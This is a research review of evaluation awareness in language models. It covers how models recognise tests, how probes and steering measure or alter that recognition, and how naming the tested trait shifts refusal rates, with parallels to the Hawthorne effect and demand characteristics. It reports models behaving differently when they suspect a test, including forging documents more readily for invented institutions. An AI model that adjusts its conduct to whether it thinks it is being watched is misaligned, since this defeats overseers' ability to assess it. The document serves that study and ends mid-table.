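# Evaluation awareness and hypothesis awareness: how naming the trait under test changes a language model's answers

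## Knowing it is a test, knowing what is tested, knowing the expected result

Evaluation awareness is a language model's recognition that someone is testing it rather than using it for a real task. Companies that build language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, use tests to help decide whether a new model is fit for release. Many of these tests are behavioural evaluations, in which the tester puts the model in a set situation, such as a moral dilemma or a request for help with a crime, and infers its tendencies from what it says or does. The inference is sound only if the model would act the same way when nobody was testing it. A model that notices the test may act differently. It may also work out which trait the test measures, or guess which result the researcher predicts, and each of these beliefs can change its answers differently.

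"Belief" and "awareness" are shorthand here. In a footnote to *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) likewise say that they mean awareness as it appears in a model's responses and intend no analogy with human awareness.

### What a test score stands for

A driving examiner wants to know how carefully a learner drives, which can't be measured directly. Psychologists call a trait or ability of this kind a construct. The examiner assesses it with an instrument, which is the whole measuring procedure: the route, the spoken instructions, the list of faults and the pass mark. Construct validity is the degree to which differences in the score reflect differences in the construct. If the examiner opens with "I'll be watching how often you check your mirrors," careless and careful learners alike start checking every few seconds.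 Their scores bunch together near the top, and the remaining differences reflect who was listening more than who drives safely.

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defined a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Its worked example is a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. The test could measure proneness to anxiety or, equally, academic ambition, since failing matters more to ambitious students. If the scores also correlate 0.45 with friends' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims, the ambition reading becomes hard to defend. On this view, validity is an argument from a pattern of evidence, and a good rival explanation of the scores can reopen it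 at any time. One such explanation is that the instructions gave the answer away.

A model's capability is a construct too, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), because nobody can measure it directly, as one can measure a person's height. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks (standard test sets for language models) and broke each into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, for instance, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the answer matches exactly. Only 53.4% of the articles offered evidence for the construct validity of their benchmark. An instrument includes the task, the metric and every word of instruction around them.

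When a model recognises a test, its score can stop measuring the intended construct. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes a model that recognises a benchmark and retrieves the answer key. Its score then reflects skill at searching the web and exploiting the benchmark, whatever the questions were about. Tests of moral judgement or honesty usually have no answer key, but the model's guess about what the tester is looking for can distort the score in a similar way.

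### One dilemma under four headers

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Construct awareness is its belief about which trait or ability the test measures. This report uses that term because no standard one exists. Hypothesis awareness is the model's belief about which result the researcher predicts.

An example shows how the three kinds of knowledge differ. A nurse, fourteen hours into a night shift she took over from a sick colleague, signs for a round of checks she never made. No patient comes to harm. Her supervisor finds out the next morning and can either (A) report her or (B) warn her privately and take no further action. The model has to pick A or B, and B is the lenient option. The dilemma is the same in every version of the prompt, and only the line above it changes.

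| Line above the dilemma | What the model learns from it | What it still has to guess |
|---|---|---|
| (none) | Nothing | Whether this is a test, and if so of what |
| "This is a test." | Someone is evaluating it | The trait; the predicted result |
| "This measures your ethics." | Someone is evaluating it, and the trait is ethics | Which answer counts as ethical; the predicted result |
| "We expect models to choose the lenient option." | Someone is studying models and predicts B | The trait; whether the researchers would welcome B or deplore it |

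Even with an empty header, a tidy story with two lettered options resembles an exam question, and a model can notice this without being told. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3.5-27B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with no added instruction about testing. In 34.5% of rollouts (single sampled runs of a model on one prompt), the model's written reasoning showed that it took the prompt for a test question.

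The header "This measures your ethics" names the trait under test but doesn't indicate which answer is ethical. It favours A if the model takes ethics to be about honest records and patient safety, and B if the model takes it to be about mercy towards an exhausted worker. If adding the header shifts the answers, the researcher has learned something about what the model associates with the word "ethics", but perhaps not much about how it would advise a real supervisor.

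The fourth header, by contrast, gives the expected direction but doesn't name the trait. The study could be about mercy, tolerance of false records, or a habit of picking the last option. The result researchers expect also may not be the one they want. Researchers who worry that models are too soft on misconduct would also expect B, but would be sorry to see it. So a model that tends to give the answers researchers want could not infer the wanted answer from the header alone.

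"Answer ethically", placed above the dilemma, is a naming instruction, meaning a sentence that states the construct. It gives no hint of a test, and a hospital manager who wanted real advice might type exactly that. The model can treat the exchange as ordinary work and still change its answer, because the instruction sets a standard for the answer to meet. Strictly speaking, even "construct awareness" is a stretch here, since the model has the name of the trait but no belief about a test. The instruction can still distort the measurement just as much. If a tester removed every sign of a test from the prompt but left those two words in, that would address evaluation awareness but not the wording effect.

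Two runs can also share the belief that this is a test but differ on what it tests. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* sorts the statements that Qwen3-32B makes in its reasoning into those about ability ("the user is testing my ability to follow instructions") and those about safety ("the user is testing my boundaries"). On the FORTRESS prompts, the model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often, depending on the condition, when it framed the test as one of ability. This correlation doesn't show that the framing caused the compliance, because the requests that prompt talk of ability may have been milder to begin with. It does show that what the model thinks is being tested helps predict its behaviour, beyond whether it knows it is being tested.

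Language models can have hypothesis awareness without being told the prediction. Their training text includes accounts of famous psychology experiments and their results, so the name of an experiment can be enough to suggest its expected result. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), which covers 41,904 trials of classic experiments run on language models, reports that some of the effects had to be "invited by naming the experiment".

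### The same beliefs in people

Psychologists and management researchers encountered all of this in human subjects decades earlier. In studies at Western Electric's Hawthorne telephone factory near Chicago between 1924 and 1933, output rose among a selected group of workers whom managers supervised intensively for the research. A 1953 methods textbook introduced the name Hawthorne effect, which now usually means that people change their behaviour because they know they are being studied. The factory studies are poor evidence for the effect, since managers changed other things at the same time.

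Later evidence is better but inconsistent. *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect* (McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne, 2014) covers 19 studies designed to look for the effect, 12 of which found at least some statistically significant evidence of it. Across the 14 studies with yes-or-no outcomes, being observed or questioned raised the odds of the measured behaviour by about 17% (95% confidence interval 6% to 30%). The studies differed so much in methods and results that the reviewers concluded that "there is no single Hawthorne effect" and put little weight on the pooled figure.

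One of the 19 studies comes close to separating the effect of being watched from the effect of knowing what is being measured. Ten paediatricians agreed to have their consultations audiotaped for a study of communication, but the researchers were counting antibiotic prescriptions for viral infections, which antibiotics do not treat. The doctors prescribed antibiotics in 46% of unobserved cases and 17% of observed ones. They prescribed less despite being misled about what was being measured, perhaps because being taped made them more careful in general. The reviewers thought the data were probably biased, so the size of the drop is doubtful.

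McCambridge and colleagues also set out the usual explanation of the Hawthorne effect, which is that people notice they are being observed, form beliefs about what the researcher expects, and shift towards those expectations out of conformity or a wish to look good. The first step is the human counterpart of evaluation awareness, and the second is the counterpart of hypothesis awareness. Most of the studies did not test whether each step leads to the next.

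Martin Orne, a hypnosis researcher at Harvard Medical School, did his best-known work on the middle of the chain. *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (Orne, 1962) starts with how obliging people become once they agree to take part in research. Orne asked some acquaintances to do five push-ups as a favour, and they asked "Why?" Others, asked to do them as part of an experiment, replied "Where?" In another pilot study, he gave people about 2,000 sheets of random digits, each requiring 224 additions, and told them to continue until he returned, but the experimenter gave up before they did, after five and a half hours.

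Orne thought such people want to be a "good subject", which for many of them means helping the study succeed. They try to work out what the experiment is really about and what would support the hypothesis. He called the sum of the cues that convey the hypothesis to them "demand characteristics". These cues include campus rumours, the laboratory, the experimenter's manner and the procedure itself. For example, anyone who takes the same test twice with a treatment in between can see that the researcher expects a change.

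Orne's "panic button" experiment shows how much such cues alone can affect results. Researchers had reported striking psychological effects when they deprived people of sights and sounds for hours. Orne and Karl Scheibe left out the deprivation and had their subjects spend four hours in a well-lit room with comfortable chairs, ice water and a sandwich. One group had a red panic button for emergencies, while ten others were told they were only controls and had no button. The groups differed in the direction the cues suggested on 13 of 14 measures, although only 6 differences passed even a lenient 10% threshold for significance.

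Orne suspected that when cues make the hypothesis too obvious, subjects "lean over backwards to be honest" and bias the result in the opposite direction. Corneille and Lush (2022), in *Sixty years after Orne's American Psychologist article*, allow for this by separating a participant's awareness of the hypothesis from the motivation to comply with it and from the strategy the participant then uses. Knowing the prediction does not determine how a person will respond to it, so some later experimenters, as in *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, reveal the hypothesis and see whether behaviour changes.

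Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good. Allen Edwards and other psychologists studied it in the 1950s in personality questionnaires, where people are readier to claim a trait the more attractive it sounds. A job applicant filling in such a form can show this bias without knowing of any study or guessing a hypothesis, because they only need to see which trait an item is about and which end of the scale looks better. The desire to look good can also conflict with the pressure to confirm a hypothesis. In the nurse's case, a respondent told that leniency is the predicted result might choose B to fit the prediction, or A to appear principled.

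### What AI researchers call these beliefs

"Evaluation awareness" is an established term for AI models. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) define it as recognising when one is under evaluation, and they built a benchmark for this ability. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, trace it through reports by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on their own models and into the *International AI Safety Report* of 2026. They also describe an outside evaluator who declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model said too often that it was being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls evaluation awareness "the blind spot of any behavioral instrument".

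Papers use the term "evaluation awareness" somewhat differently. Abdelnabi and Salem define it as recognising a test and adapting to it, so their definition covers both the model's belief and the effect of that belief. One snippet of reasoning they count as evaluation awareness is "Perhaps the user is testing my compliance with such requests", in which the model also names the trait under test, compliance. They distinguish evaluation awareness from "scenario recognition", which means the model sees that a situation is made up and has no real consequences.

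Scoring scales can also combine recognition of a test, knowledge of its purpose and effects on the response in a single number. Heidari and colleagues had another AI model grade outputs from 0 for no awareness to 3 for "strategic adaptation". *Value Leakage* (2026) uses a scale from 1 to 7 on which confident recognition of a test earns a 6. A 7 requires the awareness to be central to the model's reasoning, which must also cover the purpose of the test and clearly shape the response. A model that is certain it faces a test but doesn't know its purpose therefore cannot score a 7, and an average over many rollouts does not show which requirement was unmet.

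Some researchers have begun to distinguish kinds of evaluation awareness, though mostly not the kinds this section separates. Donnelly and colleagues distinguish recognising that a user intends an evaluation from recognising a test question, but both concern only whether there is a test. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) compared up to 37 open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download). They found only weak relationships between how well a model detects tests, how much its behaviour shifts and how far researchers can control the signal. Only 1 of 15 correlations between their measures was significant.

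"Hypothesis awareness" is not as established a term in AI research. A close counterpart is the "Unawareness" rule in *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), a set of standards for experiments on simulated societies of language models. It requires that agents not know the hypothesis, the design or the evaluation criteria, so one word again covers several kinds of knowledge. *The Effects of Demand Characteristics on Research Participant Behaviours in Non-Laboratory Settings* (McCambridge, de Bruin and Witton, 2012) found similarly loose usage in psychology, where researchers applied Orne's term "demand characteristics" to anything from knowing that one is being watched to knowing the aims of the study. It recommended that they stop using the term without qualification. The same advice would suit "evaluation awareness", because a researcher can correctly report a near-zero rate of it for a prompt whose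 first line tells the model which trait to display.

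## How models recognise a test and what that alone changes

A language model can recognise a test only from the text it is given and what it learned about tests in training, because it has no direct access to who is typing or what will happen to its answer.

### What gives a test away

Layout is the most obvious cue that a prompt is a test, as with the lettered options under the nurse dilemma. Implausible details are another. Li and colleagues recount that Claude 3 Opus, a model Anthropic released in 2024, was retrieving a fact from a long text when it speculated that someone had put the fact there "as a joke or to test if I was paying attention". Subtler cues include a user who already seems to know what a good answer looks like, or a request where a slightly wrong answer would hurt nobody. The nurse dilemma has this last cue too, because no real supervisor is waiting for the answer.

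Invented names can also reveal that a request is a test. Abdelnabi and Salem built 2,587 pairs of harmful requests that differ only in whether such names are invented or plausible. In one pair, a user wants an anti-vaccine post for a health forum whose address is either plausible or contains the word "mockplatform". They then collected passages about possibly being tested from the output of three reasoning models. Between 53% and 64% of these passages came from the versions with invented names, depending on the model. The rest came from the plausible versions, where a request for something like vaccine disinformation is still suspicious in itself. Realistic names would therefore remove only part of the problem.

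The tester can also announce the test. Jonnalagadda (2026), in *Verbalized vs Behavioral Eval-Awareness in Frontier and Frontier-Adjacent Reasoning Models*, put a notice beginning "Note: this is an evaluation" in the system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation. Most reasoning traces still did not mention a test, but the share that did rose from 7% to 45% in Qwen3-235B and from 0% to 8% in Claude Opus 4.7. In Kimi K2 it barely changed, from 2.4% to 2.6%.

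A system prompt can instead ask the model to reflect on its situation without saying what that situation is. Nayan and colleagues tried something similar, adding a "being tested" cue to the system prompt and asking 35 models to tell test prompts from real ones. The cue made 21 models worse at this and 14 better, so mentioning tests does not reliably help a model recognise one. Models trained to follow instructions tended to give the cue too much weight.

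The cues a model uses to recognise a test seem to depend on its size. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) asked six small models to classify prompts as test or real use and to explain why. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, layout and artificial-looking names made up over 90% of the reasons given. Near 12 billion parameters, that share fell to about 60%, and most of the remaining reasons involved recalling a known benchmark or working out why someone would ask the question. A model's stated reasons may not be its actual ones, so Singh and Chaudhary also traced two models' classifications to individual pieces of the prompt. Five per cent of the pieces accounted for about 70% of the signal in the smaller model and 45% in the larger one. All six models are tiny by current standards, and the trend may not continue linearly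 to frontier models.

### Three ways to detect awareness

The most direct way to measure how often a model recognises a test is to read its reasoning, which reasoning models write out before they answer. A researcher runs the model on each prompt and gives the reasoning to a second model, the judge, along with a description of what counts as recognising a test. The result is the share of runs that the judge flags.

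Judges make mistakes, though. Jonnalagadda compared one with human labels on 166 traces. It flagged every trace that the humans had, but about a fifth of its flags were false alarms. In a separate check, 17% of the quotations it offered as evidence did not appear word for word in the trace. A bigger problem is that a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning. Companies also restrict access to the reasoning. Anthropic supplied only a summary for Claude Opus 4.7, and 42.5% of that model's traces were empty because it had skipped the written reasoning.

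A second method is to ask the model directly. Li and colleagues gathered 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and followed each with up to five questions about where it came from or what it was for. They coded each answer as 1 for "test" or 0 for "real use" and averaged the codes for each transcript. They reported AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one. Random guessing would give 0.5 and perfect sorting 1. Twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

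Asking a model whether a transcript comes from a test makes it consider that possibility, even if it would not have done so otherwise. If this raises the "test" scores of all transcripts equally, their ranking stays the same, and so does the AUROC. But it may raise the scores of ambiguous transcripts more, which could change the ranking. Li and colleagues also point out that nobody has checked whether models answer such questions honestly.

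The wording of the question also greatly affects how often a model says it is being tested. On the same transcripts from a programming benchmark, GPT-5.4 answered "test" at most 5% of the time when asked about the motivation behind the interaction, and over 89% of the time when asked about its origin. Both answers could be reasonable, since a test can consist of useful work, but a researcher who asked only one question would have reported either near-total awareness or almost none. Questions that work well for one model can also fail on another, so Li and colleagues choose a separate set for each model.

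The third method, a linear probe, avoids asking anything but requires access to the model's internals. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of them. Heidari and colleagues used 16 pairs of prompts, in which one version announces a real user and the other an AI evaluator. They built the probe as follows:

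1. Record the activations at the last piece of text in each prompt.
2. Subtract the evaluator version's activations from the real-user version's, and average the 16 differences. The result, scaled to length 1, is a direction *v*.
3. For a new prompt with activations *a*, compute the dot product *a · v*, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. A high score means the prompt resembles real use, and a low score means it resembles a test.

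In each of the six models studied, the best layer separated real conversations from honesty benchmark questions with an AUROC above 0.7. Several other layers scored below chance.

Abdelnabi and Salem trained a different sort of probe. They averaged the activations over passages where the model's reasoning mentioned a test, and separately over passages where it only worked on the task. The probe told the two apart with 93% to 95% accuracy on new prompts. But passages about tests tend to contain words like "testing", and the probe may have learned to detect that vocabulary. It was also built from passages where the model stated its awareness, so its accuracy is little evidence that it can detect awareness the model doesn't state.

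A probe can use any difference between the two sets of examples to tell them apart, and benchmark questions differ from real conversations in many ways besides their purpose.

### Layout or purpose?

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, used a 2×2 design to separate a prompt's purpose (test or real use) from its layout (benchmark or chat). The model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024. Two of the four prompt sets were the usual ones, benchmark questions and real requests to a chatbot, which Devbunova matched for length. For the third, another model rewrote real requests as benchmark questions, for example by adding four answer options. The fourth was opening lines from a dialogue benchmark, which are test material but look like casual chat.

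Devbunova trained a standard probe on only the two usual sets and a second probe on all four. The figures below are the percentages of prompts each probe classified as tests.

| Prompts | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four sets |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines from a dialogue benchmark | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Real requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Real requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

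The standard probe got both of the unusual sets almost entirely wrong because it had learned to recognise the layout of a benchmark. Tone made little difference. When Devbunova had the real requests rewritten in formal academic prose without that layout, the probe classified almost none of them as tests.

Devbunova concludes that the second probe learned the underlying concept of testing, but the evidence seems too weak to show this. The prompts it classified correctly were new, but they came from the same four datasets as its training examples. The opening line of a dialogue contains little to mark it as a test, so a probe that identifies 100% of such lines has probably learned what that dataset looks like. If the second probe had learned to detect testing, it should have recognised some prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two well-known safety benchmarks, but neither probe classified any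 of them as tests.

The models' own judgements have the same weakness. Nayan and colleagues gave Devbunova's four sets to open models and asked them which prompts were tests. Gemma 2 9B's AUROC fell from 0.676 on ordinary chat transcripts to 0.508 on these sets, and the best of 32 runs reached only 0.622. So a model can score well on ordinary transcripts mostly by recognising exam layout.

These results don't rule out that models have a deeper sense of being tested. In another experiment, Nayan and colleagues rewrote prompts in ways that cut Gemma's accuracy at spotting tests from 57.5% to 33.8%. A probe trained on the original wording still separated the rewritten prompts almost perfectly (AUROC of at least 0.98), so the information was still in the activations even when the model's answers no longer reflected it.

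### Recognising a test, saying so and acting on it

The 37-model study by Nayan and colleagues is the broadest look at how test recognition varies with training, model size and reasoning. On 500 chat transcripts, 24 of the models distinguished tests from real use better than chance. The best had an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for humans. Training a model to follow instructions raised its AUROC by between 0.05 and 0.17, while making it ten times larger raised it by only about 0.07. Letting it reason before answering made no reliable difference.

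To see whether behaviour changed too, they gave 35 models 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, each in its original form and with four alternative framings. In 119 of the 140 comparisons, how often the model complied did not change significantly. On average, models complied with 18.0% of the original requests and with 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the response.

Compliance fell when the prompt said the situation was a test, but it fell even further, to 12.2%, when the prompt said the situation was real. If models simply behaved better in tests, telling them the situation was real should have had the opposite effect. Perhaps both sentences just make the request seem more serious. The choice of judge also mattered, as a simple keyword count found only one significant effect where an AI judge found 21.

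Models that were better at spotting tests were less swayed by the framing of harmful requests, rather than more. This was the only significant correlation among the measures (−0.79), and differences in model size did not explain it. Skill at spotting tests did not correlate significantly with how clearly a probe could distinguish tests from non-tests using the model's activations.

Heidari and colleagues compared internal signals with models' outputs, using 1,000 prompts from the honesty benchmark and three rollouts per prompt. At least 93.9% of each model's outputs contained no sign of awareness. The probe's score did not predict which prompts would produce such signs. The correlation between the two never exceeded 0.19, and in four of the six models it was no higher than a random direction would give.

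The researchers then tried steering the models by adding a chosen direction to their activations as they wrote. Steering towards the "test" side increased talk of being tested by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a 0-to-3 scale. So the direction has some causal effect on how much the models talk about being tested, even though it is useless for predicting when they will do so. The experiment measured talk about tests, so it doesn't show whether the models became any more honest.

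Abdelnabi and Salem measured behaviour by editing the weights of three 32-billion-parameter models to strengthen or weaken reasoning about tests, then asking them for things like a forged university transcript. The models could comply by calling a document tool, which made compliance easy to count. Before any editing, all three forged documents more readily for an invented "Test University" than for a real one (69.7% against 36.2% in QwQ-32B).

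With real names, strengthening awareness raised QwQ's compliance from 36.2% to 56.3%, and weakening it lowered compliance to 28.8%. The third model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, showed the same pattern. In Qwen3-32B, by contrast, weakening awareness raised compliance from 20.1% to 41.8%, and strengthening it raised compliance to 22.2%. Qwen3 may have complied less before the edits because it suspected a test. But the edits changed 800 rows of weights and also affected whether the models thought a scenario was fictional, so test awareness may not be the only thing they changed.

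On two other sets of harmful requests, including HarmBench, the same edits did not significantly change compliance, even though they greatly changed what the models wrote. On HarmBench, the edits moved QwQ's rate of stated awareness from 22.9% to either 0% or 54.7%. Abdelnabi and Salem suggest that the judge may have missed partial compliance in long answers. It is also possible that the edits had little effect on compliance.

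Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff also found little effect in a large 2026 study, which Jonnalagadda summarises. They inserted sentences about being tested into the reasoning of eight open models, or removed them, and then let the models continue. Insertion had almost no effect on answers to questions about safety, alignment, moral dilemmas and politics, and removal had a small effect. When models mentioned a test unprompted, their answers shifted by at most 3.7 percentage points. Schoen and colleagues, cited by Donnelly and colleagues, had earlier found that similar interventions changed how often models took covert actions. Stated awareness may therefore affect covert behaviour but have little effect on ordinary answers.

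### One notice, three messages

Jonnalagadda's own experiments, 32,170 rollouts in all, tested the effect of announcing the evaluation in the prompt. The full notice stated that "this is an evaluation", that safety researchers would review the response, and that someone would compare it "against deployment behavior", meaning the model's conduct in real use. The control prompt was "You are a helpful assistant."

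In the first experiment, Jonnalagadda gave eight models questions on general knowledge, maths, safety and truthfulness. The notice did not detectably change refusals in any of the 32 combinations of model and subject. Across the five closed models, the refusal rate changed by +0.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.8 to +2.3). The only clear change in accuracy was a 19-point gain for Qwen3-235B on general knowledge.

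The notice had large effects on the subset of safety prompts where the model's reasoning mentioned no test either with or without it. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 58.5% of 65 such prompts under the control and 24.6% under the notice. Qwen3-235B's refusal rate rose from 47.8% to 69.6% on 92 such prompts.

These numbers warrant some caution because an earlier batch of 62 prompts showed almost no change in Qwen3, and the first experiment found no change in Opus on 125 safety prompts. Jonnalagadda attributes the earlier null result to averaging over different subjects, but that can't explain why the safety prompts alone showed no change.

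Jonnalagadda also asked whether the notice works by getting the model to say that it is in a test. The initial evidence for this, from Qwen3, was probably a fluke. The rise in refusals was 22 points larger on prompts where the notice had triggered such a remark, but in a preregistered repeat with new prompts the difference was −1.7 points, with an interval from −17.5 to +13.9.

On a mixed set of test prompts and real-use prompts, the notice changed refusal rates by no more than 1.5 points in any of six models, although Qwen3's average may combine opposite shifts on safety and capability questions. The prompts' origin predicted refusals better than the notice did. With or without the notice, models refused prompts written as tests 7.5 to 13 points more often than real-use prompts. The two kinds of prompt also differed in topic and in how much harm they involved, so the models may not have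 refused more often because they recognised a test.

The last experiment used only test prompts about alignment, 297 for Opus and Qwen3 and 100 for the other models. The full notice had these effects:

| Model | Change in refusals (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −6.7 | −10.4 to −3.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | +5.4 | +1.4 to +9.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +5.0 | −1.0 to +12.0 |
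| Kimi K2 | +3.0 | −5.0 to +11.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 | −6.0 to +6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −1.0 | −5.0 to +3.0 |

The effects in Opus and Qwen3 were still in opposite directions, but they were a fraction of their earlier size. The other four results are compatible with no effect, although DeepSeek's estimate is about as large as Qwen3's and is based on a third as many prompts.

Jonnalagadda then gave the models each of the three claims by itself. No single claim had a detectable effect in any model after correction for the number of comparisons. The three separate estimates added up to −7.7 points in Opus, compared with −6.7 for the full notice, and to +5.1 in Qwen3, compared with +5.4. The simplest reading is that each claim contributes a little, but the estimates are imprecise. For Opus, the interval around the difference between the sum and the full notice's effect runs from −4.7 to +7.1,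 so the claims could reinforce or weaken one another by nearly as much as the full effect without the experiment detecting it. Jonnalagadda did not test the claims in pairs.

Only "this is an evaluation" is strictly a test notice. The mention of safety researchers hints at the trait under test, and a model could read the comparison with deployment as a request to act as it would with an ordinary customer, which might mean refusing less. The sentence that announces the test had no detectable effect by itself, so the data don't support the claim that knowing about a test makes Opus more compliant. Someone who had run only the full notice might have concluded that it does. Running the full notice alone can show that it has an effect, but identifying which message is responsible requires a separate condition for each message and enough prompts to detect effects of a few points.

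The models' written reasoning would not have answered the question either. Qwen3 mentioned a test 13 times as often as in the control when told only "this is an evaluation", and 22 times as often when given the full notice. Opus mentioned tests more often only under the full notice. Yet refusals followed much the same pattern in both models, except that they changed in opposite directions.

### Rewriting a test to look like real use

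If cues give a test away, an obvious remedy is to remove them. *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues, 2025) automated this for 371 role-play scenarios in which a character has a reason to lie. A probe first scores how much each prompt resembles real use. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then writes seven versions of the prompt to make it more natural, and the highest-scoring version replaces the original if it scores higher than the original. The models under study answer both the original and the replacement, and AI judges classify each answer as honest, deceptive or a refusal.

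Averaged over six models, deceptive answers fell by 25.5 percentage points, while honest answers rose by 12.6 and refusals by 12.8. Deception fell by 39 points in Llama 3.3 70B, whose activations the probe was trained on, and by 29 points in Claude Opus 4.1, but GPT-OSS 20B showed no significant change on any of the three measures. Taken at face value, the result means that these tests had made most of the models look less honest than they would be in real use, whereas the usual worry is that tests make models look more honest.

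But the rewriting may have changed the task. In one original scenario, the model plays an employee who has missed a deadline and wants to avoid blame, and the manager asks what happened. Claude stayed in character and invented technical problems. In the rewritten version, a user who missed a deadline asks what to tell the manager, and Claude's answer counted as honest. Playing a character who lies is different from advising a user to lie, and a model could well do the first and decline the second without considering whether it was in a test.

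Xiong and colleagues checked all 371 rewrites by hand and judged that they preserved the original intent. The user's intent may be the same, but the rewrites changed the model's role. The gain in realism also seems too small to explain a 25-point drop in deception. The share of prompts that their probe classified as real use rose only from 14.8% to 26.4%, so it still classified most of the rewritten prompts as tests.

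Singh and Chaudhary took 200 prompts that small models had confidently classified as tests. Automatically editing the prompts reversed the classification 48% of the time, and combining editing with steering reversed it about 70% of the time. A changed classification does not guarantee changed behaviour. To separate the effect of realism from the effect of changing the task, a researcher could write two more versions of each scenario: one that keeps the role-play but drops the exam-like labels, and one that asks for advice but keeps the labels. If honesty rises only when the model is asked for advice, the original test was measuring how well the model plays a liar.

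## How the model's guess about what is tested sets the direction of the change

The same test notice changed refusal rates in opposite directions in Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3-235B, perhaps because a model can know it is being tested without knowing how to pass. Similarly, a locksmith who suspects a caller is testing her will open the lock as fast as she can if she thinks the test is about skill, but ask for proof of ownership if she thinks it is about honesty.

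Abdelnabi and Salem noticed in 2025 that some of their models' remarks about tests concerned safety guidelines and others concerned capability. They left separating the effects of the two to later work.

### What the model can do and what it will do

In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, Allison Zhuang and Santiago Aranguri separated them for Qwen3-32B. They ran 55 requests from FORTRESS, a set of harmful requests worded to get past a model's safeguards, 500 times each. They picked the requests that most often led the model to write about being tested, so the results don't show how common such remarks are in general.

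Another model, GPT-5-mini, sorted the runs in three steps. It first marked whether the reasoning mentioned a test and whether Qwen3 refused. It then removed false positives, such as runs where Qwen3 interpreted its task as writing an evaluation. Finally, it classified each remaining run by Qwen3's guess about what the user was testing. "Ability" meant what the model can do, such as following instructions or producing a certain kind of text. "Safety" meant what the model will or won't do, such as whether it refuses or gives in to manipulation. A run could also be classified as both or neither.

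Under these rules, "testing if I can bypass restrictions" counts as ability, because the model treats bypassing as a skill. A run counts as safety framing only if Qwen3 attributes a safety test to the user, so debating whether to refuse is not enough. Without that rule, the safety category would include many runs in which the model was already likely to refuse, which would make a link between safety framing and refusal trivial.

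A human grader who classified 54 runs without seeing GPT-5-mini's labels mostly agreed with them. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was about 0.8 for ability and for safety. GPT-5-mini was worse at spotting mixed cases, recognising only 3 of the 8 runs the human had labelled "both".

| What Qwen3 wrote about a test | Share of all runs | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
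| Nothing | 65.1% | 34.7% |
| The user is testing ability | 10.4% | 42.6% |
| The user is testing safety | 10.9% | 79.8% |
| The user is testing both | 7.2% | 54.1% |
| A test, with no stated purpose | 4.0% | 77.2% |

(The remaining runs were too short to grade.)

Qwen3 refused more often in runs where it mentioned a test than in runs where it didn't. The difference was 8 percentage points when it described the test as one of ability and 45 when it described it as one of safety. Averaging all the runs that mentioned a test would hide this gap. Runs where Qwen3 mentioned a test without naming its purpose look much like the safety runs. Perhaps Qwen3 assumes that a test involving a harmful request is a safety test, or perhaps the most blatantly harmful requests lead to both vague suspicion and refusals.

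Ability-framed runs still complied more often than safety-framed runs when Zhuang and Aranguri steered the model's activations towards or away from test awareness. The gap was 32 points without steering, 46 points with steering towards awareness, and 24 points with steering away from it. Among the runs that mentioned a test, steering towards awareness also more than halved the share with safety framing and nearly doubled the share with ability framing. A company that tracked only how often its model mentions tests would miss that change. But steering also affects which runs mention a test, so we can't tell from these results whether it changed the framing within a run.

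Differences between requests probably explain some of the gap. The paper gives the full counts for one request, which asked for instructions for making a bomb. Qwen3 refused it in 37% of the ability-framed runs, 41% of the safety-framed runs and 19% of the runs that didn't mention a test. The two framings therefore differed by only 4 percentage points on this request. It is one request out of 55 and may be unusual, but the small difference is a good reason to run an experiment.

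### Inserting a guess into the reasoning

Zhuang and Aranguri took 52 of the requests and, for each, chose one run in which Qwen3 had not mentioned a test. They cut the reasoning at a random point, inserted a sentence beginning "Wait, the user might be testing", and let the model continue 50 times. They tried five endings for that sentence about ability, six about safety, and one generic ending.

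| Ending of the inserted sentence | Kind | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| "my ability to follow complex instructions" | Ability | 48.8% |
| "if I follow their instructions" | Ability | 53.0% |
| "my abilities" | Ability | 55.0% |
| "me for capabilities" | Ability | 55.9% |
| "if I can generate such content" | Ability | 61.6% |
| "me" | Generic | 58.7% |
| "my boundaries" | Safety | 60.4% |
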